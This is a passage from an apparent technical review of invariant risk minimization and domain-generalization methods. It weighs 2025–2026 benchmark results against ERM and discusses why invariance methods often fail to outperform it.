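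The results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed, with no clear win for IRM:

- *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) names ensembles and weight averaging as methods that outperform ERM. These combine many trained networks and don't look for invariant features. It describes CORAL, which aligns covariances across environments, as the strongest invariance method.
- *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that Fish and Fishr, which match gradients across environments, beat ERM on all the harder datasets. But the study selected models using data from the test environment, which would not be available in practice.
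- *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) used frozen networks, as the reply recommends. IRM and V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss between environments, showed no consistent gain over ERM on three datasets. A method that adapts to the causal structure of each environment gained two to four points. When the whole network trained on PACS, with photographs as the test environment, the new method, ERM and IRM all scored between 95.0% and 95.2%.

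The 2026 result with frozen networks conflicts with the DARE experiments, where IRM beat ERM on three of four datasets. Feature quality may explain the conflict. ERM averaged 62% on PACS in the 2026 study, compared with 84% on the fine-tuned features in 2022.

The theorems offer a simple explanation for the weak record. DomainBed's real-image datasets usually provide three to five training environments, so the averages for one class can reveal only two to four directions. Zhou and colleagues similarly describe the shortcuts in coloured digits, CelebA and Waterbirds as low-dimensional and strongly shifting, and say that DomainBed-style shifts can be high-dimensional and subtle. They were interpreting earlier results and did not measure the dimension in either case.

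Defenders of invariance learning can reply that DomainBed is a poor test of it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that ERM often wins because most popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes spurious features harmful. On most of the datasets examined, models that did better on familiar data also did better on new data, which should not happen if relying on spurious features hurts accuracy on the new data. The paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break a spurious correlation.

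An example from Gu and colleagues shows how large the break has to be. Suppose cows stand on grass and camels on sand in 95% of the pictures in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant predictor ignores the background because the background's reliability varies between environments. But using the background still helps in any new environment where it matches the animal in this way more than half the time. An invariance method could find the right direction, remove it, and still do worse than ERM on such a test. For this reason, I don't think the DomainBed results are strong evidence against the reply, although they don't support it either.

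Adding environments can also reduce accuracy. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that require features to have the same distribution, given the label, in every environment. Each new environment adds constraints, so the best invariant representation can't gain information about the label and may lose some. In an experiment with a fixed training budget, accuracy on new data rose with the first few environments and then fell. The fixed budget may account for part of the fall, since each added environment leaves less training for the others. But if a feature is useful in most hospitals and unreliable in one, adding that hospital makes the method discard the feature everywhere. The theorems rule out this loss by assuming that the core features behave the same way in every environment.
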